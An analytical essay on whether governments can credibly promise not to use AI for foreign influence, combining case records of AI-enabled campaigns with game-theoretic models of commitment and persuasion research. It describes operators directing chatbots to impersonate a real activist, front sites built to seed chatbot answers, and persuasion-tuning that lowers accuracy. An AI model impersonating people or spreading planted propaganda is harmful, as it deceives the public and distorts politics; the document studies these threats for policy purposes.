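# Can states credibly commit to not using AI for foreign influence?

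## How governments use AI to influence politics abroad

Governments have long tried to shape politics in other countries, openly through speeches, broadcasters and cultural centres, and secretly through front groups, planted news stories and forged documents. Recently, they and the firms they hire have also begun using generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) give an early example in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary campaign, an AI-generated recording spread online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate denied it and lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Nobody has firmly established that Russia made the recording or that the recording decided the election.

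Some governments have offered or signed promises not to interfere in one another's politics. Whether other states could believe a promise not to use AI for such interference depends first on how governments use it.

### What counts as an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised effort by a government, or by people working for it, to change opinion or political outcomes in another country. It is covert when it hides or falsifies who is behind a message, and AI-enabled when it uses AI to write, translate, target or post messages, or to converse with people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concentrates on covert operations. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes while concealing the identity or intentions of those responsible.

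Public diplomacy is the activity most similar to an influence operation, but the government addresses a foreign public under its own name, so the audience can discount what it hears accordingly. States spend heavily on it. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels turning ChatGPT into public diplomacy tool* reports that Israel allocated 545 million shekels, about $145 million, to it for 2025. Espionage gathers secrets and usually needs no audience. Hacking means breaking into computer systems, and it contributes to an influence operation only when the intruder publishes or doctors what it stole.

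Domestic propaganda is harder to separate from foreign influence, because the same institutions often do both. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, does not try to separate them. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only four link a government to an audience abroad. The others include a Kenyan campaign aimed at Kenyans, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, and two commercial firms with no confirmed government client.

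### What AI changes at each stage

An influence operation has roughly six stages: planning, choosing audiences, producing content, running accounts, spreading the material and measuring the result. AI helps with all of them, but with some much more than others.

Iranian operators used Claude to draft doctrine manuals, project portfolios and target databases. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed programme office. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude for personnel management, including a scoring system for deciding whom to dismiss and employment contracts that required political loyalty.

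AI helps influence campaigns choose audiences by sorting large amounts of data. A Turkish technology company built a commercial platform for targeting Malaysia that combined census figures with millions of voter records. It tailored messages on race, religion and royalty to each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies.

The change is most visible in content. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 invented news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story in opposite political directions for different readers. But operators seldom leave all the work to AI. When OpenAI published its first report on such campaigns in May 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that operators were mixing human and AI work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators combining AI with ordinary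 websites and social media accounts, sometimes using several AI models in one workflow.

Operators of fake accounts give each persona a face, a biography and regular habits. The platform aimed at Malaysia managed about a thousand of these personas. A newer method, which governments could also use, is to have AI hold conversations. Operators linked to the exiled Iranian movement had Claude study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the style, and then talk politics with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI.

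AI has helped governments least with spreading their content. Nimmo argued in 2024 that an operator who can generate any amount of content still has to get it in front of people in a credible way. Two years later Anthropic found that most of the content it traced drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest real reach came where state media carried the material on radio or television. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise links reach to the popularity of the posting accounts, not to the use of AI. Some operators have responded by trying to look respectable. The International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that OpenAI traced to Russia in August 2026, claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the institute's reach as modest and its infrastructure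 as substantial.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, may loosen this bottleneck. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue worries most about these agents, which could run a campaign from reconnaissance through distribution (quoted in Drozdiak 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*).

Measurement is the least clear stage. Operators write progress reports for their superiors or clients, increasingly with AI, and have an incentive to exaggerate their results. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify. Outside investigators mostly use the Breakout Scale, which rates how far material spreads, from Category One, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale does not measure whether the material changes anyone's mind, let alone a vote,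 which *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats as an open question.

The ratings can be wrong. OpenAI at first placed one operation, whose videos featured an AI newsreader, in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and independent researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged.

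### Four governments' operations in 2025 and 2026

Much of the public record of these operations comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company can examine what customers type into its own models, but neither can see operations that run on a competitor's model or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The record therefore overrepresents operators who chose American products and got caught.

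**Russia.** The operation that OpenAI has rated highest so far targeted Latin America. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, 8 October 2026) named it "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, an invented persona who supposedly led a think tank called the Social Research Center. The centre hired local researchers. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

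*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of the group's fabrications. One was an audio clip of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In the other, which appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial. OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five, a level it had never reported before.

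The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The centre's unwitting staff produced most of its published work. Much of this operation could have gone ahead even if Russia had given up AI altogether.

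The Russian operator in the Central African Republic relied more heavily on AI. This person used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the mercenary company Wagner Group set up and funded in 2017, and told the model to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories. To listeners, the stories sounded like local journalism. Anthropic put the operation in Category Four and linked the operator to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner and that Anthropic believes Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled since late 2023. The people behind Dark Clark asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, though OpenAI did not attribute their work to a particular agency.

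**China.** OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first likely belonged to a private technology company working for provincial governments. Governments can deny their links to such proxies, which may be companies, groups or people acting for them. The company's staff posed as Americans of various backgrounds and posted comments and cartoons about data centres raising household electricity bills, often with links to real news stories. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy in several languages, and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI could not determine which institution its members worked for.

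Neither campaign had much effect. OpenAI rated the activity Category One and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. The company has a stake in the subject because it builds data centres and a related network of accounts was spreading false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, so its warnings about the significance of the case deserve more caution than its evidence about the accounts. OpenAI also found it odd that the operators used American AI, since China's "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese open-weight models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a few months earlier ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

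**Iran.** Anthropic removed three accounts whose users worked in or for state propaganda institutions, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is under the culture ministry. The users turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, planned to expand to 20, and disguised the posts as the work of foreign writers or ordinary citizens. One user explained that the role of cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director" of these stories. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of the operations attributed false claims to American research institutes, including Brookings and RAND. Some of the material went to Iranians at home through domestic messaging platforms. Anthropic rated the activity Category Three.

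Another Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", targeted editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, with more appearing after the war began. OpenAI rated it Category Four, although the articles often attracted few comments. The company thought the activity resembled a commercial campaign for hire and did not name a client.

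Anthropic linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A single operator ran the campaign, which involved about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and wrote testimony about Sudan's civil war for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions not to mention the UAE. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience, and rated the operation Category Three.

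### Planting material for chatbots to repeat

All of these campaigns addressed human readers or listeners. In a newer kind of operation, the operators write for chatbots instead, hoping the chatbots will pass the message on to people.

AI models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and many chatbots also search the web when a user asks something. An operator who fills the web with pages that resemble neutral research, phrased as the questions people are likely to ask, may therefore supply the chatbot's answer. The user then sees the claim in the chatbot's even tone and may never visit the original page. This is more likely to work on subjects about which little else has been written. Drozdiak notes that the odds also improve because many news publishers block AI companies from copying their sites.

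Russian operators have had some success in spreading propaganda through chatbots. CASM Technology, a laboratory that studies online information, found that chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. The British think tank Demos published the work in July 2026.

The best-documented case from a democracy is Israel's. In August 2025 its government signed a multimillion-dollar contract with Clock Tower X, the firm of former Trump campaign adviser Brad Parscale. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* counts at least 11 front websites that followed. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the contractors prepared nine of them by building a mock AI platform and testing which content it would pick up. ChatGPT cited none of the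 sites when Axios tried it.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy appeared a year later. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game AI for propaganda* (2026), it looked like an American think tank and published 124 reports, totalling about 560,000 words, in nine days. It had no named staff, no physical address and apparently no legal existence. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three of its articles through an AI detector, which classed everything but the bibliographies as machine-written. Not all of the content was crude. The institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) compared how ChatGPT and Reddit handled 20 questions about an antisemitic conspiracy theory and reported that ChatGPT refuted it every time.

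Tests conflict on whether chatbots cite Hanover. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited Hanover in reply to neutral questions. Midlane (2026), in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, ran similar checks and found no such citations. The results may both be right, because chatbots change often and can answer the same question differently each time.

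Hanover is also partly covert and partly overt. Piro, the company that made the site, registered it with the US Justice Department, as the law requires of anyone working for a foreign government. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports a small disclaimer at the foot of the page. Visitors who scrolled down could learn who had paid for the site, but people who asked a chatbot might not.

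### Why governments talk about restraint

The United States shows why a government might want an agreement. People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that before the November 2026 midterm elections, Russian campaigns were trying to discredit lawmakers who support Ukraine, Chinese campaigns were targeting particular races that bear on China policy, and Iranian campaigns were trying to undermine faith in the electoral system. The Trump administration had closed the main FBI and intelligence offices that worked against such campaigns, arguing that the offices curtailed free speech.

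The United States has also run influence operations. Reuters reported in 2024 that the CIA had begun a covert campaign on Chinese social media in 2019, and that the US military had used fake accounts in the Philippines during the pandemic to disparage a Chinese vaccine. Both operations started before today's chatbots existed. China is thus a target of influence operations as well as a user of them. Iran is too, since the exiled opposition's fake accounts targeted Iranians while Tehran's institutions targeted foreigners.

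Governments that cannot build their own capability for influence operations can now buy it from private firms. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) identified an Israeli company, BlackCore, that had trained Angolan government employees and supervised them in launching an influence operation. French authorities have investigated the same company over alleged interference in France's municipal elections of March 2026.

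A government in this position can gain from its rivals' restraint and has something to offer in return, which is the usual starting point for a bargain. It also has a reason to keep the tool and deny using it. Asked about the midterm campaigns, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said China is "opposed to the dissemination of disinformation for ...".

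## What makes a promise between rival states believable

A government gives up nothing by making a statement like the Chinese embassy's, and one that planned to keep interfering would make it too. Political scientists call this cheap talk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, treats private diplomatic assurances as the standard example of cheap talk.

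Promises between companies are easier to believe because courts can enforce them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that the right to be sued allows a company to borrow money or sign a contract. No court could force a major power to call off a covert campaign, so its rivals have to judge whether it would still want to keep its promise when it had a chance to break it. A promise is a credible commitment if the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it, which gives others reason to believe it.

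A government can sign an agreement in good faith and still find, two weeks before a close election in a rival country, that it has a strong reason to break it, so sincerity at signing is not enough to make the promise believable.

### Tying hands and paying in advance

A government can change its own incentives so that keeping the promise is in its interest. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of doing so. Leaders can tie their hands, by arranging to be penalised later if they break their word, or sink costs, by giving up something now that they cannot recover. Fearon was writing mainly about threats, and the standard example of a sunk cost is mobilising troops. In the model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands.

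Governments usually tie their hands through laws and public pledges. Schelling noted that when the US executive branch negotiates under a law that Congress cannot change in time, its partners can see that its position is firm. By the same logic, a statute barring an intelligence service from running covert campaigns abroad would bind a government more tightly than a minister's speech. A public pledge binds leaders because the people who hear it can punish them for backing down. Fearon, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, called these penalties "audience costs".

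Secrecy weakens both devices. Schelling pointed out that a government cannot stake its reputation on a promise if nobody can observe whether it kept the promise. Covert influence operations are designed to go unobserved, and citizens cannot punish a leader for a campaign they have never heard of.

Voters may also not want to punish a leader who breaks the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would penalise a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. But they also cite a survey experiment from which Takei (2025) concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, so the question remains open. For influence operations, Patell and Guest's doubt is probably justified, since many voters would see the operation as a blow against a hostile government.

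Sacrifices made in advance have a different weakness. A government could disband a propaganda unit or close its front companies to show that it was serious, but Patell and Guest argue that a state planning to cheat would do the same, because it gains at least as much from its rivals' trust as an honest state does. They are writing about an AI so powerful that its owner could dominate other countries. The stakes of an influence operation are far smaller, but the same reasoning applies. AI also weakens the signal further because it can now do much of the work of writers and translators, so a government could dismiss those staff and still run influence operations.

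CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds two kinds of cost in its work on signalling in AI policy. Instalment costs fall due later, as when a state agrees to pay for continuing checks on its AI systems. A state pays reducible costs up front but can earn them back. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which the state deposits assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. This would work even if voters did not care, but it would need an arbiter to decide whether the state was behind a given campaign, and the accused government would contest every finding.

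### Repeated dealings

Rival states also deal with each other repeatedly, and a government that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperating tomorrow. Schelling thought that many agreements were enforceable only because of this prospect, and he gave an example of how to use it. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they split the sum into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one instalment, and both can see what they would lose by stopping. Two governments could do something similar by promising not to interfere in one election and extending the promise if both sides kept it.

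Game theorists study this situation as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models the enforcement of international agreements this way.

A simple version uses five quantities. In each period, say a year, a government receives R if both sides hold back, P if both interfere, and T if it interferes while its rival holds back, with T > R > P. The fourth quantity, δ (delta), is the weight the government puts on the next period, so at δ = 0.9 a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit now. The fifth, q, is the chance that the rival detects a period of cheating and traces it to the government. In this version, one such discovery ends the deal for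 good.

A government that cheats gains T − R at once. With probability q it then loses R − P in every later period. Added up over the whole future, with each period discounted by δ, that loss comes to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Restraint holds when the immediate gain is no larger than the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

T − R ≤ δq(R − P)/(1 − δ)

Suppose a government gains 2 by cheating once (T − R = 2) and loses 2 in each later period without cooperation (R − P = 2). The units are arbitrary, and these numbers and the results below are illustrations, not estimates for any real government. At δ = 0.9 the future loss totals 18, so a chance of discovery (q) of about 11% is enough to deter cheating. At δ = 0.6 the future loss is only 3, and q must reach 67%. A patient government can therefore make a believable promise even if its rival would miss most violations, but an impatient one cannot.

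Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similarly modest requirement in a game where two countries agree to pause the development of advanced AI. In that example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and an undetected breakout 3.2, and a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout. But a country in Gan's game that detects cheating in time can restart its own programme and wipe out the cheater's advantage, whereas exposing an influence operation after the vote does not remove the winner from office. In that case, only the loss of future cooperation can deter the operation.

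How soon cheating is discovered matters, as well as how likely it is to be discovered. Fearon's 1998 model includes a detection lag, the time during which a cheater profits before the other side responds. The lag and the states' impatience enter Fearon's condition for cooperation only as a product, so doubling the lag makes cooperation as hard to sustain as doubling the rate at which governments discount the future.

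Elections also lengthen the relevant period. If the chance to interfere comes only every four years, an annual weight of 0.9 becomes about 0.66 over a four-year period. With the same payoffs per period, the required q rises from 11% to 52%.

Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not assured. Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the AI game. Mutual interference likewise remains an equilibrium here, because a government that expects its rival to interfere anyway gains nothing by holding back.

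### When the accusation is wrong

So far the rival has never accused an innocent government. In practice, investigators sometimes misjudge a campaign, as OpenAI did when it overrated the reach of the operation with the AI newsreader, and a mistake about who was responsible would be more serious. Let f be the chance, in any period, that the deal collapses although the government kept its word. The condition becomes:

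T − R ≤ δ(q − f)(R − P)/(1 − δ + δf)

False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. First, the deal may end even if the government complies, so only the extra risk from cheating, q − f, deters it. Second, a deal that can collapse by mistake will not last as long, so protecting it is worth less. With the same payoffs, δ = 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 10%, q must reach 31%, compared with 11% without false alarms. At δ = 0.6 and the same false alarm rate, it must reach 87%.

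Ending the deal for good over one mistake is harsh, and milder penalties are possible. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models them in a cartel. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below an agreed level, the firms compete fiercely for a fixed time and then go back to cooperating. In the model nobody ever cheats, yet price wars still happen occasionally. The firms have to go through with them because cheating would become profitable if they let a low price pass out of trust.

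Suspending the influence deal for five periods instead of ending it permanently makes it more valuable to governments that keep it, by nearly 40% in the example with false alarms. But suspension is a weaker deterrent, so q must now reach 47%. Two governments that expect many mistaken accusations would therefore have to choose between a fragile deal and one that requires them to be better at catching violations.

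A verification system can improve without giving unambiguous proof, because the condition above depends on the gap between q and f, and that gap can widen while the evidence stays uncertain. During the Cold War, American officials wanted systems that would give clear-cut evidence about Soviet compliance. O'Neill (1991) argued in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that a more ambiguous system could both deter violations better and raise fewer false alarms.

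### Each side has its own calculation

Each government has its own T, R, P and δ, and its own chance of being discovered. The deal holds only if both governments meet the condition. Suppose one government has the payoffs used so far, while the other suffers little from mutual interference, so its R − P is 0.5. At δ = 0.9 and without false alarms, the first will keep its promise only if its chance of being discovered is at least 11%, and the second only if it is at least 44%. If each has a 20% chance of detecting the other, the first government's promise is believable and the second's is not. Once the first realises this, it has no reason to hold back either.

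In Fearon's 1998 model, lopsided agreements between two equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to renege. But a state that suffers little without a deal can insist on better terms, and sometimes only an agreement tilted in its favour will hold.

Fearon also argues that if governments expect no version of an agreement to be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain hard over it, since one of them may as well accept the other's terms with no intention of observing them. When many states quickly sign a broad pledge, it may therefore be because none of them expects it to bind. Long and bitter talks can be a sign that governments expect an agreement to last, because the more they value the future, the more a favourable text is worth to them and the longer they will hold out for it.

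AI can change several of these quantities at once, and a deal that would survive each change alone may not survive them together. Suppose T − R = 2, R − P = 2 and δ = 0.9, and the rival catches 20% of violations, above the 11% required. If AI makes covert campaigns cheaper and more effective, so that T − R rises to 3, the threshold rises to 17% and the deal survives. If AI instead makes campaigns harder to trace, so that q falls to 13%, the deal also survives. If both happen, q is 13%, below the 17% threshold, and the deal fails.

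It is uncertain whether AI has raised T that much, since most of the AI-made material that investigators have traced drew little engagement. AI's effect on q is also mixed, because operators who use ChatGPT or Claude expose their activity to the companies that run those models, while operators who run open-weight models do not.

AI could also help an agreement hold by making mutual interference more damaging to both countries, which lowers P and increases R − P. In the example, raising R − P from 2 to 3 brings the threshold back down to 11%, so the deal holds again with q at 13%. Governments would have more reason to keep a promise not to run AI-enabled campaigns if they feared such campaigns enough on their own territory.

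### Leaders, proxies and third parties

In the model, a state is a single decision-maker whose aims never change. Real governments differ, mostly in ways that make their promises harder to believe.

A signal that would convince others if a state's intentions were fixed may fail to convince them once they consider who might be in charge next. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In the repeated game, expected turnover lowers δ. Suppose a government values next year at 95% of this year but sees a 20% chance that a new leader, on either side, will abandon the deal regardless. The effective weight on next year is then 0.76, and the required q rises from about 5% to 32%. A leader near the end of a final term has an even weaker incentive to comply, because the benefit of cheating comes now and a successor faces the consequences. Laws help because they bind successors until someone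 repeals them. Patell and Guest think that continuing diplomacy also helps, because it lets rivals keep checking whether a government's aims have shifted.

Proxies create a different difficulty, because a government may keep its promise while a contractor, a patriotic group or an ambitious official breaks it. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate efforts to restrain an arms race. Rivals can accept the excuse that the proxy acted alone, but then every government will use it, and q falls. If they reject it, they will sometimes end the deal with a government that never ordered the violation, and f rises.

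When conduct cannot be observed, Schelling suggested tying the promise to something others can see, even if it is not what they care about. An employer who cannot identify a thief, for example, may hold all the staff responsible for missing stock. Similarly, a government would promise to stop its contractors from using AI for foreign influence, and would take responsibility if they did, even if it had not ordered them to. This would give it a reason to control the firms it hires. Russia, China and the UAE would all have trouble accepting this rule, since deniability is one reason to use a proxy.

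Having several rivals makes accusations less reliable. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces many possible attackers, sees only noisy evidence of which one struck, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, it becomes the natural suspect, which makes it easier for others to attack without being suspected. Wolitzky told MIT News that, for example, if the United States automatically blamed Russia and China for cyberattacks, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

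The problem has arisen with hacking. American experts suspected the Chinese government of a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. But Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that the intruders could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country that had planted a false trail.

Any outsider with the same tools can cause false alarms in a deal between two states. If Washington and Beijing promised each other restraint, an Iranian or commercial campaign that looked Chinese could end the agreement, and a third government that disliked the agreement would have a motive to stage one. AI probably makes impersonation easier, since a model can imitate the language and habits of another country's operators. In the example above, an f of 10% nearly tripled the detection rate that restraint requires. Bringing the third government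 into the deal would remove its motive for some operations but also add another party whose own condition has to hold.

### Open and closed societies

The likely parties differ most in how open they are. In an open society, foreigners can publish, advertise and start accounts with few restrictions, so an influence operation can easily reach the public. A closed government filters the internet and controls the main news outlets, which keeps many foreign messages out. This suggests that a closed government gains more by cheating on an open one than it risks losing if the open one cheats too.

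An open society is also easier to watch. Reuters uncovered the CIA's campaign on Chinese social media, and American disclosure law put the Israeli contractor behind the Hanover Institute on the public record. Closed governments have no free press or comparable disclosure registers, so evidence about their operations comes mostly from foreign companies, researchers and intelligence services. An open government that cheats is therefore more likely to be exposed, often by its own citizens.

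The table gives an invented example of what follows for a deal, with δ at 0.9 and no false alarms.

| | Government of an open society | Government of a closed society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating (T − R) | 1 | 3 |
| Loss per period if the deal ends (R − P) | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating | 4% | 33% |
| Chance of discovery assumed | 40% | 20% |

On these numbers, only the open government can make a believable promise. Two closed governments could also fail to make believable promises to each other if neither could monitor the other well enough.

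The asymmetry is weaker in one respect than the table suggests. Closed governments are also exposed to foreign influence, as the CIA's campaign and the fake accounts aimed at Iranians show. They may fear it more than open governments do, because they see it as a threat to the regime and not just to one party's chances in an election. If the closed government's R − P were 3, the threshold would drop from 33% to 11%, and its promise would become believable.

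An open government could also offer concessions in exchange for restraint. In the model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), the state that fears cheating can offer better terms on other disputes as long as the deal lasts, and withdraw them if it detects a violation. Suppose the open government in the table offers a concession, such as lighter sanctions, worth 1 per period. The closed government's R − P rises to 2, and the required q falls from 33% to 17%, just under the 20% assumed. The open government's own promise remains believable even after it makes the concession. But its voters might not accept concessions in exchange for a promise that they cannot see anyone keeping.

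The other way to close the gap would be for the closed government to accept more monitoring. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a state to attack. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A government that restricts foreign media because it fears for its survival would face a similar risk if it let outsiders examine its propaganda offices and contractors.

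## What a state gains by breaking the promise

In the repeated game, a government keeps its promise only if the gain from cheating once, T − R, is small enough compared with what it would lose if its rival found out. So far that gain has been an invented number. Evidence that helps to estimate it comes from the record of great powers meddling in elections before AI and from experiments on how far AI can change people's minds.

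### What past interventions achieved

The political scientist Dov Levin built the main dataset on election meddling. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2016) counts cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried to help or hurt one side in another country's national election through an act that carried a significant cost, such as funding a campaign or making a public threat. Praise for a candidate and ordinary election monitoring did not count. An intervention was covert if the average voter did not know about it, or did not know it was connected to the election.

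Levin counted an intervention as covert only if it had at least one reliable source, such as an official admission, government documents or testimony from a participant. He did not rely on public accusations, which were often false. Many of the Soviet cases come from notes that a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled to the West. In a typical American case, Washington secretly gave millions of dollars to a Thai party before the 1969 election, and US records document the purpose. The dataset stops in 2000 because evidence of covert action takes years to emerge.

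Levin found 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They affected about one in nine competitive national elections, and 64% were covert. *Banning Covert Foreign Election Interference* (Knake 2020) counts 53 covert American cases. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the data to 2014 and reports 37.4% more cases.

Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* compared 698 elections in 121 countries, controlling for economic growth, the incumbent's previous result and other factors. On average, the side a great power helped gained about 3 percentage points of the vote. Overt interventions added 5.4 points and covert ones 2.3 (Knake gives 2.2). The covert estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main model, but it rises to 3.2 and becomes significant when Levin compares only similar elections. Levin's standard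 errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1 to 10 points for overt interventions and −0.5 to 5 for covert ones. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the evidence that overt intervention works better is weaker than Levin suggests.

It is also hard to be sure that the interventions caused the gains, because great powers do not choose elections at random. Levin argues that they mostly intervene in close races, since a likely winner has little reason to accept help that comes with obligations and a hopeless candidate is not worth the money. The results held in a comparison of similar elections, but that comparison could account only for differences Levin could measure. It would miss, for example, an intelligence officer's private sense that a candidate was about to surge.

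By Levin's account, a great power learns from its local ally how voters would react to its intervention, then acts openly where they would welcome it and secretly where they would resent it. A state that promised to give up covert influence would keep the stronger tool, open intervention, such as President Trump's efforts to sway an election in Argentina, which Levin discussed with the Ralph Bunche Institute. Between rivals, however, open intervention may be useless. An open endorsement from Moscow or Beijing would probably hurt an American candidate, so it could not replace a covert campaign.

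The covert average also includes much more than messages. The great powers secretly paid for campaigns, flew in advisers and, in the Philippines in 1953, drugged a candidate before a press conference. The 2.3 points therefore probably overstate the effect of covert messages alone.

Even a gain of that size rarely changes who wins. Of the 53 covert American cases, Knake found only four in which the United States backed a winner and the margin was under 5 points: Malaysia in 1959, Peru in 1962, Panama in 1984 and Bulgaria in 1991. Soviet help saved India's Congress party perhaps eleven seats in 1977, when it lost more than 150. But Levin estimates that Soviet help added about 2 points to the vote of Willy Brandt's Social Democrats in West Germany in 1972. They won by 230 seats to 225, and without that help they would have lost by 216 to 236.

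Governments evidently thought interfering was worthwhile, since about 44% of the interventions were repeats by the same power in the same country. The charter of the Organization of American States forbids intervention in any form, but Knake counts seventeen elections in which the United States has covertly interfered since the charter took effect. Officials often said afterwards that they had acted only because the other side was interfering too, yet Levin found just seven elections in which the two powers backed opposing sides. This suggests that a rival's restraint would not have removed the motive to interfere, which is discouraging for a reciprocal deal.

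### How persuasive AI is in a conversation

AI is very persuasive in conversation with people who agree to talk with it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American study had 2,306 participants. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). These figures are changes in how people rated the candidates, not in votes cast.

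A government would not need the most advanced model to get such results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27%. The researchers expect such methods to matter more than larger models or messages tailored to the individual. Anyone with enough skill can apply them to an open-weight model. The methods also made the models less accurate, which would matter less to a propagandist than to most users.

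Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. On a 100-point scale, AI out-persuaded the debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7.

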